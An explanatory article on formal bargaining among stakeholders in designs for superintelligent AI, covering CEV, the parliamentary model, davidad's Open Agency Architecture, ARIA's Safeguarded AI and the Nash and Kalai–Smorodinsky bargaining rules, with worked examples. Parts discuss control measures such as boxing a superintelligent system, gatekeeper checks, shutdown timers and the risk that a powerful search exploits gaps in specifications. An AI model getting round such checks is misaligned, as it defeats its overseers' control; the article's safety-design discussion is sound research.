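# Formal Bargaining Among Stakeholders in Designs for Superintelligent AI

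## Where the idea came from and the concepts it needs

Formal bargaining among stakeholders is a way of deciding what a very powerful AI should do when those it serves want different things. A stakeholder is any person, company or state on whose behalf the AI acts. The designers record what each stakeholder wants in a form a computer can work with, and an algorithm looks for a plan such that no other plan would be better for everyone. Much of the mathematics comes from economics, where John Nash pioneered the formal theory of bargaining in 1950.

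Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, considers two nations, allies or enemies, deciding whether to deploy one extremely powerful AI together, and a couple buying a household robot. Either machine will have to make compromises between its owners, so somebody has to decide how much each owner's wishes count. If the owners can't agree, they can each get their own machine. The couple would then have two robots working against each other, and the nations could enter an arms race that leaves each side less time to make its system safe. The shared machine would never be built, so it wouldn't matter whose values it ought to serve. A scheme for sharing an AI therefore has to be one the parties would accept, and a complicated negotiation is itself a reason for them to give up.

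### Extrapolated wishes and imagined delegates

An earlier proposal tried to reduce the conflict before anyone had to settle it. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) gives the example of Fred, who wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. He guesses box A and asks for it, but the diamond is in box B, so granting his request would not give him what he wants. Yudkowsky uses "volition" to mean what Fred would have chosen had he known where the diamond was. Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) applies this idea to all of humanity by having a superintelligent AI act on what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and had become more like the people they wish they were. The extrapolation changes values as well as factual beliefs. If Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred but also hopes to outgrow hatred, his volition does not include the murder.

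Some conflicts would survive all this improvement, so Yudkowsky has the AI act only where extrapolated wishes "cohere rather than interfere". This differs from a majority vote because a strong, clear preference among 10% of humanity might cancel a weak and muddled one among 60%. The AI also needs less agreement to block a narrow set of futures than to steer into one. Where nobody can predict how human wishes will develop, it leaves options open. But Yudkowsky called the quantities used in these judgements ad hoc, and before he finished the essay he had decided that the first version of the AI might not need the rules on coherence and influence.

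Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, Yudkowsky's account from 2016, says more bluntly that the AI should leave a matter alone where volitions fail to cohere. The AI would protect people from another AI that turns them into paperclips, because nearly everyone would want that, but it would stay out of pizza toppings, on which people will never agree. This rule helps much less when two groups want incompatible things for the same planet. A commenter under the article points out that many people have preferences about the world at large, and that satisfying any of them takes resources from the others. The commenter then asks why everyone should get equal weight if the purpose is to avoid a fight. Equal weight would take influence away from almost every researcher, investor and regulator. The natural way to keep the peace would be to give each individual enough influence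 that they have no incentive to defect, which is already a bargaining argument.

The idea of bargaining itself came from moral philosophy. In 2009 the philosopher Nick Bostrom described a "parliamentary model", developed with Toby Ord, for a person who doesn't know which moral theory is true. Each theory gets delegates in an imaginary parliament in proportion to how probable the person thinks it is. The delegates trade support across issues and vote, and the person does what the parliament decides. Someone who assigns 90% probability to egoism and 10% to utilitarianism would live mostly for themselves but might donate some income to the causes utilitarians find most urgent, because the utilitarian delegates would use their influence to support those causes. The delegates negotiate as though each option's chance of winning were equal to its share of the votes, which keeps a bare majority from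 deciding everything.

Bostrom called the parliamentary model "far from a complete formal model". *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty*, a 2014 forum thread, quotes this remark, and its participants tried to supply the missing mathematics. One participant identified a problem that arises when the parliament makes a single decision between two options. If theory 1 rates option A vastly worse than option B, while theory 2 rates A slightly better and is slightly more probable, the parliament picks A. Another participant proposed replacing voting with bargaining. Each delegate would have a numerical scale of value, and the Nash bargaining solution would select the deal that maximizes the product of the parties' gains. In *The parliamentary approach to moral uncertainty*, Newberry and Ord (2021) kept voting but preferred a version in which an option's chance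 of winning is proportional to its support.

By then Yudkowsky had already borrowed the parliament for CEV. The version described on Arbital is meant to let a small group that cares intensely, such as vegans, protect animals from a majority that would gain little from hurting them. Thomas Cederborg's *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* traced the borrowing and identified a serious flaw involving what the delegates expect to happen if they fail to agree. Yudkowsky accepted the objection in 2023.

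### From delegates to a calculation

A parliament of extrapolated people needs an AI that can predict what billions of humans would want after a great deal of thought. Designs from 2017 onward require less of the AI. Critch doubts that anyone will find an ethical principle so compelling that everybody accepts it at once, and takes disagreement as given. His model doesn't require anyone to become wiser first. It represents each party by a utility function (how much it values each outcome) and a set of probabilities (what it believes), and he asks which ways of running the machine are efficient given those values and beliefs. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) develops the same theory.

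By the end of 2022, the approach was part of a full design for a powerful AI. *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, by davidad (David Dalrymple), proposes AI services that help human representatives express what they want in a formal language. This produces preference models, machine-readable records from which software can compute utilities. A "bargaining solver" then uses these models to choose how the AI will behave. The proposal aims for a formal property that conservatively implies limits on some of the worst outcomes and a minimum of good ones, such as everyone having the resources for at least their previous standard of living. davidad says it does not aim for coherent extrapolated volition (CEV). He compares his approach to law, which has reduced bad things over the centuries by drawing bright lines around them. He intends the AI as a stop-gap that would hold off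 catastrophe while people work out the philosophy that something like CEV depends on.

Dalrymple then took the idea to ARIA, a British research funding agency. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) plans an interface for eliciting goals from stakeholders and a process in which diverse groups use "quantitative bargaining solutions" to help them deliberate about acceptable risks. In October 2024, ARIA's call for proposals, also titled *Safeguarded AI* (2024), offered £3.4 million for social, economic and legal research, including bargaining methods for "irreconcilable differences" in goals, risk tolerances and preferences. The programme's focus has since changed. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, its thesis was rewritten in May 2026 around tools for formal verification and their use in cybersecurity, and Dalrymple is now a technical adviser.

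Replacing extrapolated preferences with elicited ones loses much less in Fred's diamond case than in the murder case. A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes, so Fred's assigns a high number to having the diamond and none to box A itself. An AI that combines those numbers with its own accurate model of the world would give him box B, much as Yudkowsky wanted. An AI built on Critch's theory judges what serves Fred by Fred's own beliefs, so it would give him box A unless it had observed something that Fred himself would count as evidence for box B. In the murder case, Fred's wish for Steve's death goes into his utility function along with the hatred behind it, and only a separate safety rule or Steve's own part in the bargaining would count against it.

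### Alice, Bob and a cake

An example from Critch and Russell introduces the theory's terms. Alice and Bob own a robot that is about to receive a cake. It can give the whole cake to Alice, the whole cake to Bob, or half to each. Alice values no cake at 0, half a cake at 20 and a whole one at 30, and Bob values his own share the same way. Each person's assignment of numbers to outcomes is their *utility function*. It also describes their preferences between gambles. Since 20 is two thirds of 30, Alice is indifferent between half a cake and a two-in-three chance of a whole one.

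The cake will be red or green, and neither Alice nor Bob cares which. Alice is 90% sure it will be red, and Bob is 90% sure it will be green. These are their *priors*, the probabilities they assign before the robot has observed anything. Critch and Russell assume that each knows the other's prior and still disagrees after taking it into account. They call this assumption critical because people normally shift their views somewhat when they learn that someone else disagrees.

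After the robot looks at the cake, each person's *likelihood* is the probability they had assigned to what it saw. If the cake is red, Alice's likelihood is 0.9 and Bob's is 0.1. Likelihoods multiply across independent observations, so after three red cakes Alice's would be 0.729 and Bob's would be 0.001.

A *policy* is a complete rule saying what the robot does after every possible history of observations. Here the only observation is the colour, so a policy is one instruction for red and one for green, which makes nine policies in all. To get Alice's expected utility from a policy, multiply the utility of each outcome by the probability Alice gives it, and add. Take the policy "all to Alice if red, all to Bob if green". For Alice it comes to 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 0 = 27. For Bob, who uses his own probabilities, it comes to 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 30 = 27. An even split regardless of colour gives each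 of them 20. So both prefer the first policy, which is in effect a bet on the colour of the cake. (They can't both be right to expect more than 20 from it.)

| If the cake is red | If the cake is green | Alice expects | Bob expects | Pareto optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all to Alice | all to Alice | 30 | 0 | yes |
| all to Alice | half each | 29 | 18 | yes |
| all to Alice | all to Bob | 27 | 27 | yes |
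| half each | all to Alice | 21 | 2 | no |
| half each | half each | 20 | 20 | no |
| half each | all to Bob | 18 | 29 | yes |
| all to Bob | all to Alice | 3 | 3 | no |
| all to Bob | half each | 2 | 21 | no |
| all to Bob | all to Bob | 0 | 30 | yes |

A policy is *Pareto optimal* when no other policy is better for one stakeholder without being worse for another, judged by each stakeholder's own expected utility. Five of the nine policies are Pareto optimal. The even split is not, because the bet gives both people 7 more in expected utility. Always giving Alice the cake is, so a policy can be Pareto optimal without being fair.

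The robot may also pick between policies at random before it starts. Choosing between the policies in the second and third rows of the table with a fair coin gives Alice an expected utility of 28 and Bob 22.5, and no policy improves on that for both. The *Pareto frontier* is the set of expected-utility combinations that Pareto-optimal policies give. On a graph, it consists of the table's five Pareto-optimal pairs and the straight lines joining neighbouring pairs.

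The point on the frontier that Alice and Bob would accept depends on the *disagreement point*, the utility each stakeholder gets if they reach no agreement. Suppose that without a deal, a coin toss decides who gets the whole cake, giving each an expected utility of 15. Each will then refuse any policy that gives them less than 15, which rules out both ends of the frontier and leaves three of the five policies. If Bob had a private source of cake worth 20 to him, he would also refuse the policy that gives him 18, so a better fallback would get him a better deal. For Critch's two nations, the fallback is that each has its own AI. MIRI's *New paper*, an announcement of Critch's result by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where he worked, lists unequal fallbacks among the problems still to solve.

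Adding Alice's utility to Bob's and taking the largest total can't settle which of the three remaining policies is best, because the two utilities have no common unit. A utility function describes how one person ranks outcomes and gambles. Multiplying all of Bob's numbers by ten, to give 0, 200 and 300, changes none of his rankings, so no choice he could make would reveal which scale to use when adding his numbers to Alice's. But the scale can change which policy wins. On the original scale, the bet wins with 54 against 47 for each of the others. After the multiplication, the bet totals 27 + 270 = 297, and the policy that halves a red cake and gives Bob a green one wins with 18 + 290 = 308.

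Multiplying all of Bob's utilities by ten doesn't change which outcomes are Pareto optimal, because the test compares his utilities only with each other. It doesn't change the Nash rule's ranking either, if the rule multiplies the two parties' gains, because every product rises tenfold. Bargaining rules are therefore appealing for a machine that rival nations are to share, since nobody has to decide whose wishes are more intense. A participant in the *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty* thread likewise argued that putting all moral theories on one scale looks like an indirect form of utilitarianism, while separate scales still allow compromise.

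But separate scales leave the thread's puzzle about "vastly worse" and "a tiny bit better" without an answer. With only two options, each party's scale runs from its worse option to its better one, so the vast difference and the tiny one both equal the full length of the scale. And if Bob is starving while Alice is only slightly hungry, the calculation reflects this only to the extent that hunger changes which gambles Bob would accept.

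## How the Open Agency Architecture bargains over preferences

Unlike Alice and Bob, real people do not have exact utilities and probabilities written down, and much of the Open Agency Architecture (OAA), which davidad published in December 2022, is designed to produce them. Only one component does the bargaining. Before it runs, AI services help people describe the world and what they want from it, and training produces policies that perform well according to those descriptions. Afterwards, the stakeholders vote on the result, and other systems carry it out. davidad deliberately separates describing, planning and acting, and compares this with MuZero, a game-playing program that learns a model of its game and uses that model to plan its moves.

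Suppose two countries want one AI to run the dams on a river that flows through both. The upstream country mainly wants electricity. The downstream country wants flood protection, and water for its farms in summer. Forecasters would model what each action leads to, and a broader group of stakeholders would state how much they value each outcome. davidad is aiming for a far larger system, one that would end the period in which someone could cause a global catastrophe with AI. But when a commenter objected that this was far too ambitious, he agreed that the work should start with much simpler worlds.

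### From wishes to candidate policies

First, the agenda-setting system helps the countries' representatives agree on which principles and outcomes they are willing to negotiate about. It produces a list of things to describe, which for the river might include flood heights, electricity and irrigation. If nobody raises fishing, neither country's preferences will include it, and later calculations will not add it.

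Modellers are AI services that take real-world data and ideas from human experts and write a formal model of how the river behaves. The experts' job becomes something like code review. Some modellers look for events that the current model allows but that would astonish a hydrologist, since such an event may mean that the model is wrong. A version-control system, like those programmers use, records each edit, which stakeholders have reviewed it, where one stakeholder defers to another, and where they "agree to disagree". Where nobody can give exact odds, the resulting world model uses credal sets, which are sets of probability distributions, instead of a single distribution.

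Elicitors similarly turn each stakeholder's wishes into a preference model, written in the formal language of the world model. Some elicitors test these models by looking for scenarios that satisfy everything a stakeholder has asked for but that the stakeholder would hate. For example, if the downstream country asked only that the river never rise above a certain height, an elicitor might propose a plan that leaves the riverbed dry, and its representatives would then add a minimum height.

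Preference models have their own version control, because each one depends on a particular world model. If the modellers replace one flood height for the whole river with separate heights for twelve towns, the downstream country has to restate its preferences for each town.

davidad relies on conversation with stakeholders here. He contrasts this with Stuart Russell's work on provably beneficial AI, in which the machine infers what people want, largely from their behaviour. The choice rests on his belief that getting through the present stage safely does not require teaching a machine very much of what humans value. Kolly and Segerie, in *Davidad’s Bold Plan for Alignment*, an explanation from April 2023 that davidad proofread, give two typical wishes: don't raise anyone's probability of dying, and don't physically hurt people. Most of the wishes take this negative form, and a few describe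 the job that the stakeholders want done.

davidad hopes to write many of the limits as boundaries around people and things, which the AI must not cross. This has an odd consequence, which he points out in the annex to the same post. The system could protect people from violence and pandemics, but probably not from cancer, because cancer develops inside the boundary. So every stakeholder might share a wish and still be unable to get it through this design.

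Reinforcement learning, which trains a policy by trial and error to raise a score, then searches for policies inside the world model. It needs a single score, but each country has its own utility function, so davidad proposes training policies on many different weightings of the preferences. The table gives invented utilities for four ways of running the dams, with each country using its own scale from 0 to 100. The last three columns add the two countries' utilities under different weights.

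| Dam policy | Upstream utility | Downstream utility | Equal weights | Upstream counts triple | Downstream counts triple |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power first | 90 | 20 | 110 | 290 | 150 |
| Balanced | 70 | 60 | 130 | 270 | 250 |
| Farms first | 40 | 80 | 120 | 200 | 280 |
| Fixed schedule | 50 | 50 | 100 | 200 | 200 |

The balanced policy wins when the two countries have equal weights. The power-first policy wins when the upstream country has triple weight, and the farms-first policy wins when the downstream country does. The fixed schedule cannot win under any weighting, because the balanced policy is better for both countries.

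These weights are only used to search for policies, so nobody has to decide that one country matters three times as much as its neighbour. If the downstream country had written its utilities on a scale ten times larger, the same three policies would still win, just at different weights.

During training, a verified simulator searches for ways the current policy could go wrong by running futures in which whatever the world model leaves open, such as the rainfall in a dry year, turns out badly. It uses branch and bound, splitting the possible futures into groups and discarding a group once it has proved that the worst case isn't in it. Other AI systems may suggest where to look next. A bad suggestion slows the search but can't make its answer wrong, so davidad can use very capable AI here without having to trust it. If this works at the necessary scale, which he treats as a hypothesis, the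 resulting policies have proven limits on how badly they could do, relative to the world model.

### The bargaining solver

davidad describes the solver in a single sentence. It "calculates the utility to each stakeholder of deploying each policy" and then selects a Pareto-optimal bargaining solution. It therefore needs the candidate policies, the preference models and the world model, and it passes on one policy, or a lottery over several.

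In the river case, the solver would calculate the two utility columns of the table and eliminate the fixed schedule because it is not Pareto optimal. Power first, balanced and farms first are all Pareto optimal, so choosing among them requires a bargaining formula and usually a disagreement point.

"Pareto optimal" here can only mean optimal among the policies that training produced. Both countries might prefer a fifth way of running the dams to the balanced one, but if reinforcement learning never found it, even a good formula won't let the solver select it.

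Any random choices would use numbers from a source that anyone can check, such as the public service drand. A lottery between policies allows more compromises, as it did for Alice and Bob, but rivals would need to trust the draw. Without such a source, whoever ran the computer could secretly repeat the draw until their favourite policy came up. If the countries agree to use the number that drand will publish at noon tomorrow, neither can know it in advance and both can look it up afterwards.

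The 2022 post doesn't name a formula, and davidad's April 2023 annex mentions only a bargaining solution over the Pareto frontier. He named a formula in August 2023, in *A list of core AI safety problems*. The last of its thirteen problems is an ethical obligation to propose plans that come as close as possible to fair improvements for all citizens, both by their own standards and by an impersonal standard of well-being. davidad also gives a practical reason, which is that engineers and governments have to be able to work together without hiding their goals.

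Davidad's solution is to accept different models and specifications from all stakeholders and look for "a Nash bargaining solution with respect to the random dictator policy". A random dictator policy picks one stakeholder at random and lets that stakeholder choose, and here it supplies the disagreement point. In a later reply to a critic, he limited the dictator to plans that leave nobody worse off than a world without superintelligence. The Nash rule comes from the 2023 list, not the original design, and ARIA's later documents leave the formula open again.

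The same list includes the reason the parties are humans with recorded preferences. Some people expect superintelligent AIs to settle conflicts among themselves by agreeing to merge their values. davidad thinks humans could not take part in such a deal as full parties. He would therefore keep the superintelligent system in a box and accept only plans for limited tasks, provided the plans pass the safety checks. The AI would not have to care about humans for their own sake.

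### The vote on the result

Before the stakeholders decide whether to deploy the solver's policy, a review process gives them reports on what it would do and on where the world is heading without it. They decide by a weighted majority vote or by some other procedure that a weighted majority prefers. In Kolly and Segerie's account, the safety checks at this stage also include attacking the policy to find its weaknesses and studying the inside of the trained network. davidad expects that at least one stakeholder would want the network studied even if the formal proofs made it unnecessary.

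Stakeholders might reject a policy that their own utility functions favour, because the solver's only information about their wishes comes from the preference models, which can be wrong. For example, the downstream country might learn from the report that the river's salmon will die out, which nobody had thought to put on the agenda. Its representatives can vote no without first expressing the objection in a formal language. davidad does not specify what happens next. Presumably the elicitors go back to work and the status quo continues in the meantime.

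Unlike the Nash rule, a majority vote can leave the losing side below the disagreement point. If a third country joins and the votes are split 40, 35 and 25, any two countries can approve a policy over the third's objections. They can also block a policy the third badly needs until the agenda changes in their favour. The voting weights therefore give countries bargaining power, and the design leaves open who sets them.

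If the vote passes, a top-level policy takes charge. It makes high-level decisions and delegates detailed work to smaller, short-lived policies that each handle one task. For the river, it might set a target level for each reservoir and leave separate controllers to operate the gates. Other systems estimate the state of the world from sensor data, which makes tampering harder.

All of these policies have time limits. Kolly and Segerie explain that the reward turns negative if a policy does not wind down by its deadline. In 2022 davidad thought the founding coalition might set the top-level limit at some number of decades, weighing the harm of locking things in for that long against the time needed to solve alignment more fully. Kolly and Segerie give a week as an example for the top-level policy and a minute for the narrow ones. The length matters to stakeholders because a country that does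 badly in a one-week deal can renegotiate the following week, so it will probably accept a worse result than it would if the deal lasted for decades. The 2023 list also includes a "shutdown timer" that lets people change course periodically. davidad adds that it works only if the safety limits are good enough to keep most humans physically and mentally intact until the timer runs out.

### A political bargain in place of the right goal

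One of Kolly and Segerie's main criticisms is headed "Political bargain in place of outer alignment". Outer alignment means giving an AI an objective that captures what people really want. In the OAA, the objective comes from a negotiation, which they warn could be politically difficult and complex to organise. Somebody would have to decide whether the stakeholders are countries, religions, companies, or generations (including people who don't exist yet), how to represent and weight them, and how to measure what each gains and loses in every scenario. They hope that most stakeholders would put human survival first and that testing would expose harmful wishes. They still consider the approach's robustness uncertain, and the resulting AI would be carrying out an action big enough to change the course of history.

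Much of this criticism holds even if the solver works perfectly. If the people who speak for both countries also own the power companies, the solver will find a policy that is Pareto optimal for the power companies, and every proof about that policy will be correct.

davidad's case for the design, in the annex to the same post, treats the negotiation as an advantage. Companies and governments that are racing to build powerful AI will be more willing to join a coalition if they can see how it will govern the result, and that this is better for everyone than the status quo. The argument depends on their believing that the race could end in catastrophe even for the winner. davidad thinks this belief is already fairly common among the people who matter, and that others will come round to it. He expects other benefits as well. Governments could defend limits on computing power as a matter of fairness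 and public benefit as well as safety. Early versions of the system might even help them decide how to divide money and computing power among AI research projects.

He concedes the point about power, though. Anyone who imposes such an architecture must also be "saying something substantive about who gets to be high-bargaining-power stakeholders". He suggests citizens' assemblies and elected representatives but gives no method for choosing between them.

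The governance case is a good answer to the worry that rivals would never cooperate. It is a weaker answer to the worry about the goal itself, because we can infer little about people outside the coalition from its members' consent. Outsiders depend on the safety limits, or on someone in the bargaining caring about them, so the minimum standard of living that davidad wants to guarantee is very important.

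davidad also aims for less than his critics do. His bargain would expire, so it has to be tolerable only until its deadline. In the comments on his 2022 post, he imagines Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, objecting that the OAA would "route around the central problem". davidad says he would accept the charge if the central problem is to build a system that humanity would happily defer to forever. He calls his plan a compromise, proposed because time is short and theory has not advanced enough.

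Soares summarizes the plan without stakeholders, as an attempt to prove that a policy will put two near-identical strawberries on a plate and have no other large effect. He lists as an obvious difficulty that anything able to find such a policy also puts adversarial pressure on the theorem. Adding stakeholders makes this worse because the search must also satisfy their preference models, and a powerful search could exploit any gap between a country's wishes and its model. As a precaution, davidad would have people settle all questions of value while drafting the specification, with help only from AI assistants no smarter than humans. The superintelligent system would then argue only that a given plan meets the specification.

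In the 2023 roadmap, davidad wanted AI companies to commit formally to the plan by 2028 and an international consortium to start building it by 2029. The bargaining mechanism had to be ready in time for the companies' commitment. He expected it to resemble the S-process, an algorithm that the Survival and Flourishing Fund uses to combine its evaluators' judgements when awarding grants. Reviewing the post about two years later, one of its two authors praised davidad's success at building coalitions but worried that nobody had publicly prototyped the idea, even in a simple video game. International coordination had also turned out to be a bigger obstacle than the reviewer had thought.

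### Safeguarded AI

By then davidad, whose name is David Dalrymple, was running a research programme at ARIA. In March 2024 he added a note to the OAA post, describing it as largely outdated by his programme thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, which he still considered an open agency architecture. The programme had £59 million and a narrower first target: to build a "gatekeeper", an AI that checks whether another AI stays within agreed limits in one application, such as balancing an electricity grid.

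The first version of the thesis named social choice theory, the study of how to turn many people's preferences into one decision, as part of its method. In *ARIA's Programme on Safeguarded AI*, Heitzig (2024) told a mailing list of social choice researchers about this and reported that Dalrymple wanted to work with them.

Dalrymple argues that a method for making AI follow any specification is dangerous if the specification ignores some of the people it affects. The thesis therefore includes research on group deliberation, which also covers go/no-go decisions about each new deployment, release or publication. These decisions serve the same purpose as the OAA's review vote. The solver has a smaller role than in the OAA, since researchers are asked to "suggest" bargaining solutions that could help.

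The October 2024 call for proposals from Dalrymple's programme included more detailed suggestions. One, nearly the same as the OAA's solver, was to use reinforcement learning on existing data to explore the Pareto frontier, then find a policy that implements a bargaining solution in a reasonable number of rounds. Another was to combine stakeholders' rules about what a system must achieve and avoid into one score for a whole course of events. The programme also sought ways to learn what risks a society will accept. Engineers in nuclear power and aviation draw curves that relate the number of deaths in an accident to how often accidents of that size happen, and ARIA wanted to adapt these curves to AI. For instance, a public might tolerate a blackout every few years that kills one person, but insist that one killing thousands be almost impossible.

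This part of Dalrymple's programme funded six teams. Markus Brill's team, which Heitzig joined, came closest to the bargaining problem with its project on combining people's preferences about AI safety. Aviv Ovadya's team worked on specifications produced by public deliberation. The other four worked on AI that follows the law, better formal models of society, the governance of AI research organisations, and ways to verify safety without exposing private information.

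Brill's project has since studied a step that comes before bargaining. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues, 2026) examines which options a society should rule out, and leaves the choice among the rest to a later step. Each person reports a utility for every option and a cut-off above which they find options acceptable. The paper gives three reasons for ruling an option out: too few people approve of it, it disproportionately disadvantages a minority, or a clearly better option exists.

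The rule for minorities adapts work by the economist Hervé Moulin from the early 1980s. A group can block an option if every member disapproves of it and they all prefer a large enough share of the other options, where the required share depends on the group's size. A group with 30% of the voters must agree that more than 70% of all options are better, so it can block roughly the worst 30% by its own ranking. Moulin proved that groups can't have more blocking power than this without sometimes leaving nothing to choose from. The disapproval condition is new. Without it, the rule can throw out options that almost everyone approves of and keep one that nobody approves of.

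The rule gives a different result from the solver when applied to the four dam policies. Suppose each country counts as half the voters and approves of any policy worth at least 45 to it. A single country can then block a policy only if it prefers more than half of the four policies to that one. The upstream country can block "farms first" because it disapproves of that policy and prefers the other three. The downstream country can block "power first" for the same reason. The balanced policy and the fixed schedule pass.

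The solver would have kept both blocked policies, because each is Pareto optimal. It would have dropped the fixed schedule, which passes here because both countries approve of it. If neither did, they could block it together, since they both prefer the balanced policy.

On its own, the veto rule can let through an option that hardly anybody approves of. Dong and colleagues therefore recommend a version that also requires majority approval and makes a group's blocking power depend on how much support the challenged option has. They combine it with a test for clearly better options. They tried various rules on five datasets about political elections, the ethics of AI and moral decisions. Every rule that could violate one of the three principles in theory also violated it in the data. A method like this suits a gatekeeper, whose job is to keep an AI within limits. It would not be enough to run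 the dams, because somebody still has to choose between the policies that pass.

ARIA cancelled the machine-learning part of the programme while this work was under way. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, an interview from November 2025, Dalrymple explained that every leading model of the past year had been more capable than he expected, and that many of the abilities he had planned to fund would soon exist anyway. ARIA moved the £18 million for that part to the programme's mathematical tools. The cancelled part would have trained policies that a computer could verify, and a bargaining solver needs such policies to choose from.

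Nora Ammann then took over as director and rewrote Dalrymple's thesis in May 2026. Ammann judged that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely, and turned to making society more resilient. The research topics still include bargaining solutions, now also for cases where nobody fully knows the stakeholders' preferences or attitudes to risk. Ammann wants specifications to reflect roughly what the affected public "would endorse on reflection", which is closer to Yudkowsky's extrapolated volition than to the stated wishes that the OAA was going to record.

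The tools part of the programme, which includes the research on collective preferences, has no money left to award, and the whole programme ends in late 2027. The programme, formerly Dalrymple's, most recently awarded £22 million to eight projects researching whether AI can help prove that widely used software and hardware are secure.

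## Choosing one policy among the efficient ones

The solver in davidad's design discards every policy that another policy beats for everyone, which usually leaves several. Some of these may benefit one stakeholder and hardly anyone else. In the example of the two countries on the river, now with rounder numbers, power first is worth 10 to the upstream country and 2 to the downstream one. The balanced policy is worth 6 to each, and farms first is worth 2 upstream and 9 downstream. If the countries reach no agreement, both get 0. A solver that maximized only the upstream country's value would choose power first, and that choice would be efficient because any other policy would leave the upstream country worse off.

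*Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision* (Kıbrıs 2008) describes the general version, serial dictatorship. The parties choose in a fixed order. The first narrows the outcomes to those it likes best, the second narrows those to its own favorites, and so on down the list. The result is always Pareto optimal, and serial dictatorship passes nearly every other test that economists apply to bargaining rules. But it fails symmetry, the requirement that parties in identical positions get identical treatment.

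### Nash's rule

Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, asked what conditions a settlement between two rational people should meet, and proved that only one formula meets them all. Economists usually list four conditions, or axioms:

1. Pareto optimality: the winning outcome is on the Pareto frontier.
2. Symmetry: if the parties could swap places without changing the possible outcomes or the disagreement point, they get equal utilities.
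3. Scale invariance: rewriting one party's utilities in other units, or counting them from another zero, doesn't change which outcome wins.
4. Independence of irrelevant alternatives: if some options disappear but the winning outcome is still available, it still wins.

Under the formula, the solution is the outcome that maximises (u₁ − d₁)(u₂ − d₂), where u₁ and u₂ are the parties' expected utilities from an outcome and d₁ and d₂ are their utilities at the disagreement point. Only outcomes that leave neither party below that point are eligible. In the river example, d₁ and d₂ are both 0, so the products are 10 × 2 = 20 for power first, 6 × 6 = 36 for balanced and 2 × 9 = 18 for farms first.

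The countries may also agree to lotteries between policies. Moving some probability from the balanced policy to the power-first policy gives the countries 6 + t and 6 − t, which lowers the product to 36 − t². Moving probability s to the farms-first policy instead gives a product of (6 − 4s)(6 + 3s) = 36 − 6s − 12s², which is also below 36. The Nash rule therefore selects the balanced policy, which gives each country 6.

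Nash's proof is short and can be followed with the same numbers. Dividing each country's utilities by 6, its gain at the winning point, turns balanced into (1, 1), power first into about (1.67, 0.33), and farms first into (0.33, 1.5). None of these pairs adds up to more than 2. If one did, a lottery between it and (1, 1) could reach a product above 1, and (1, 1) would not have won.

Suppose the countries were in a bigger negotiation, where they could have any two utilities, from 0 upwards, that add up to 2 or less. Their positions would be identical, so the first two conditions would require (1, 1). This outcome is also available in the real negotiation, so by the fourth condition it remains the solution when the imaginary outcomes are removed. The third condition lets us change back to the original units, which gives (6, 6).

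### The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule

Economists have argued most about the fourth condition. Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, proposed a different set of axioms that also leads to a single rule. Their rule starts from the most that each party could hope for, meaning its highest utility from any outcome that leaves the other no worse off than disagreement. It then gives both parties the same fraction of the gain they could have hoped for, and makes that fraction as large as possible. If m₁ and m₂ are the two maximums, the chosen outcome satisfies

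(u₁ − d₁) / (m₁ − d₁) = (u₂ − d₂) / (m₂ − d₂).

The upstream country could hope for 10 and the downstream country for 9, so u₂ must be 0.9 × u₁. Every lottery between power first and balanced gives the countries a total of 12. Therefore 1.9 × u₁ = 12, so u₁ is about 6.32 and u₂ about 5.68. Each country gets 63% of what it could have hoped for. The AI would run power first with a probability of 7.9% and the balanced policy otherwise.

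Monotonicity replaces Nash's fourth axiom. In one version, neither party may end up worse off when new outcomes become available, provided that the most each could get stays the same. Demuynck (2026) proves in *Bargaining Solutions* that this version is sufficient. The table shows how the two rules respond when the list of policies changes. Each pair gives the upstream country's utility first.

| Policies available | Nash | Kalai–Smorodinsky |
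|---|---|---|
| All three | (6, 6) | (6.32, 5.68) |
| Balanced missing | (6.14, 5.38) | (6.06, 5.45) |
| Farms first missing | (6, 6) | (7.50, 4.50) |

If training hasn't yet found the balanced policy, the Nash rule picks a lottery between the two extremes that is worth 6.14 to the upstream country. Once training finds the balanced policy, the upstream country gets only 6, so it would have been better off if the search had stopped early. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, both countries gain from the discovery.

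In the last row, the policy "farms first" has failed a safety check and been removed. The Kalai–Smorodinsky lottery had given it no probability, but the downstream country still gets 1.18 less without it, because the most that country could hope for has fallen from 9 to 6. The Nash outcome doesn't change.

No rule can have both of these properties and also meet the first three conditions. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules are each the only rule that satisfies their own list of conditions, and the two can select different policies. Studtmann (2025), in *Justice as Optimific Bargaining*, derives a "Kantian solution" that satisfies everything, but the parties cannot always reach the outcome it selects. Studtmann offers it as an ideal for practical rules to approximate. A solver can't always use it directly, because the solver has to return a policy that the AI can run.

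### Turning a bargain into control weights

A machine built on Critch's theory multiplies each stakeholder's expected utility by a control weight and adds the results, instead of multiplying gains together. It then takes the action with the highest total. Evidence later changes the weights, but they need starting values. *The Geometric Importance of Side Payments*, an online essay about such weights, notes that Critch suggested bargaining as a direction for future work.

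A bargain can supply the weights because every point on the Pareto frontier maximises some weighted sum of utilities. If we plot all the available pairs of utilities on a graph, they form a shape without dents, since lotteries are allowed. At any point on the frontier, we can therefore draw a straight line that touches the shape and leaves all of it on one side. The line's equation is w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ = constant, where w₁ and w₂ are the weights. The stakeholders don't need to share beliefs, since each can calculate expected utility from their own probabilities, as Alice and Bob did with the cake.

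On the river, the balanced policy beats power first when 6w₁ + 6w₂ is more than 10w₁ + 2w₂, so the upstream weight must be smaller than the downstream one. It beats farms first when the upstream weight is more than three quarters of the downstream one. Any upstream-to-downstream ratio between 0.75 and 1 therefore selects the balanced policy. A range of ratios works because (6, 6) is a corner of the frontier, where lines of many different slopes can touch it.

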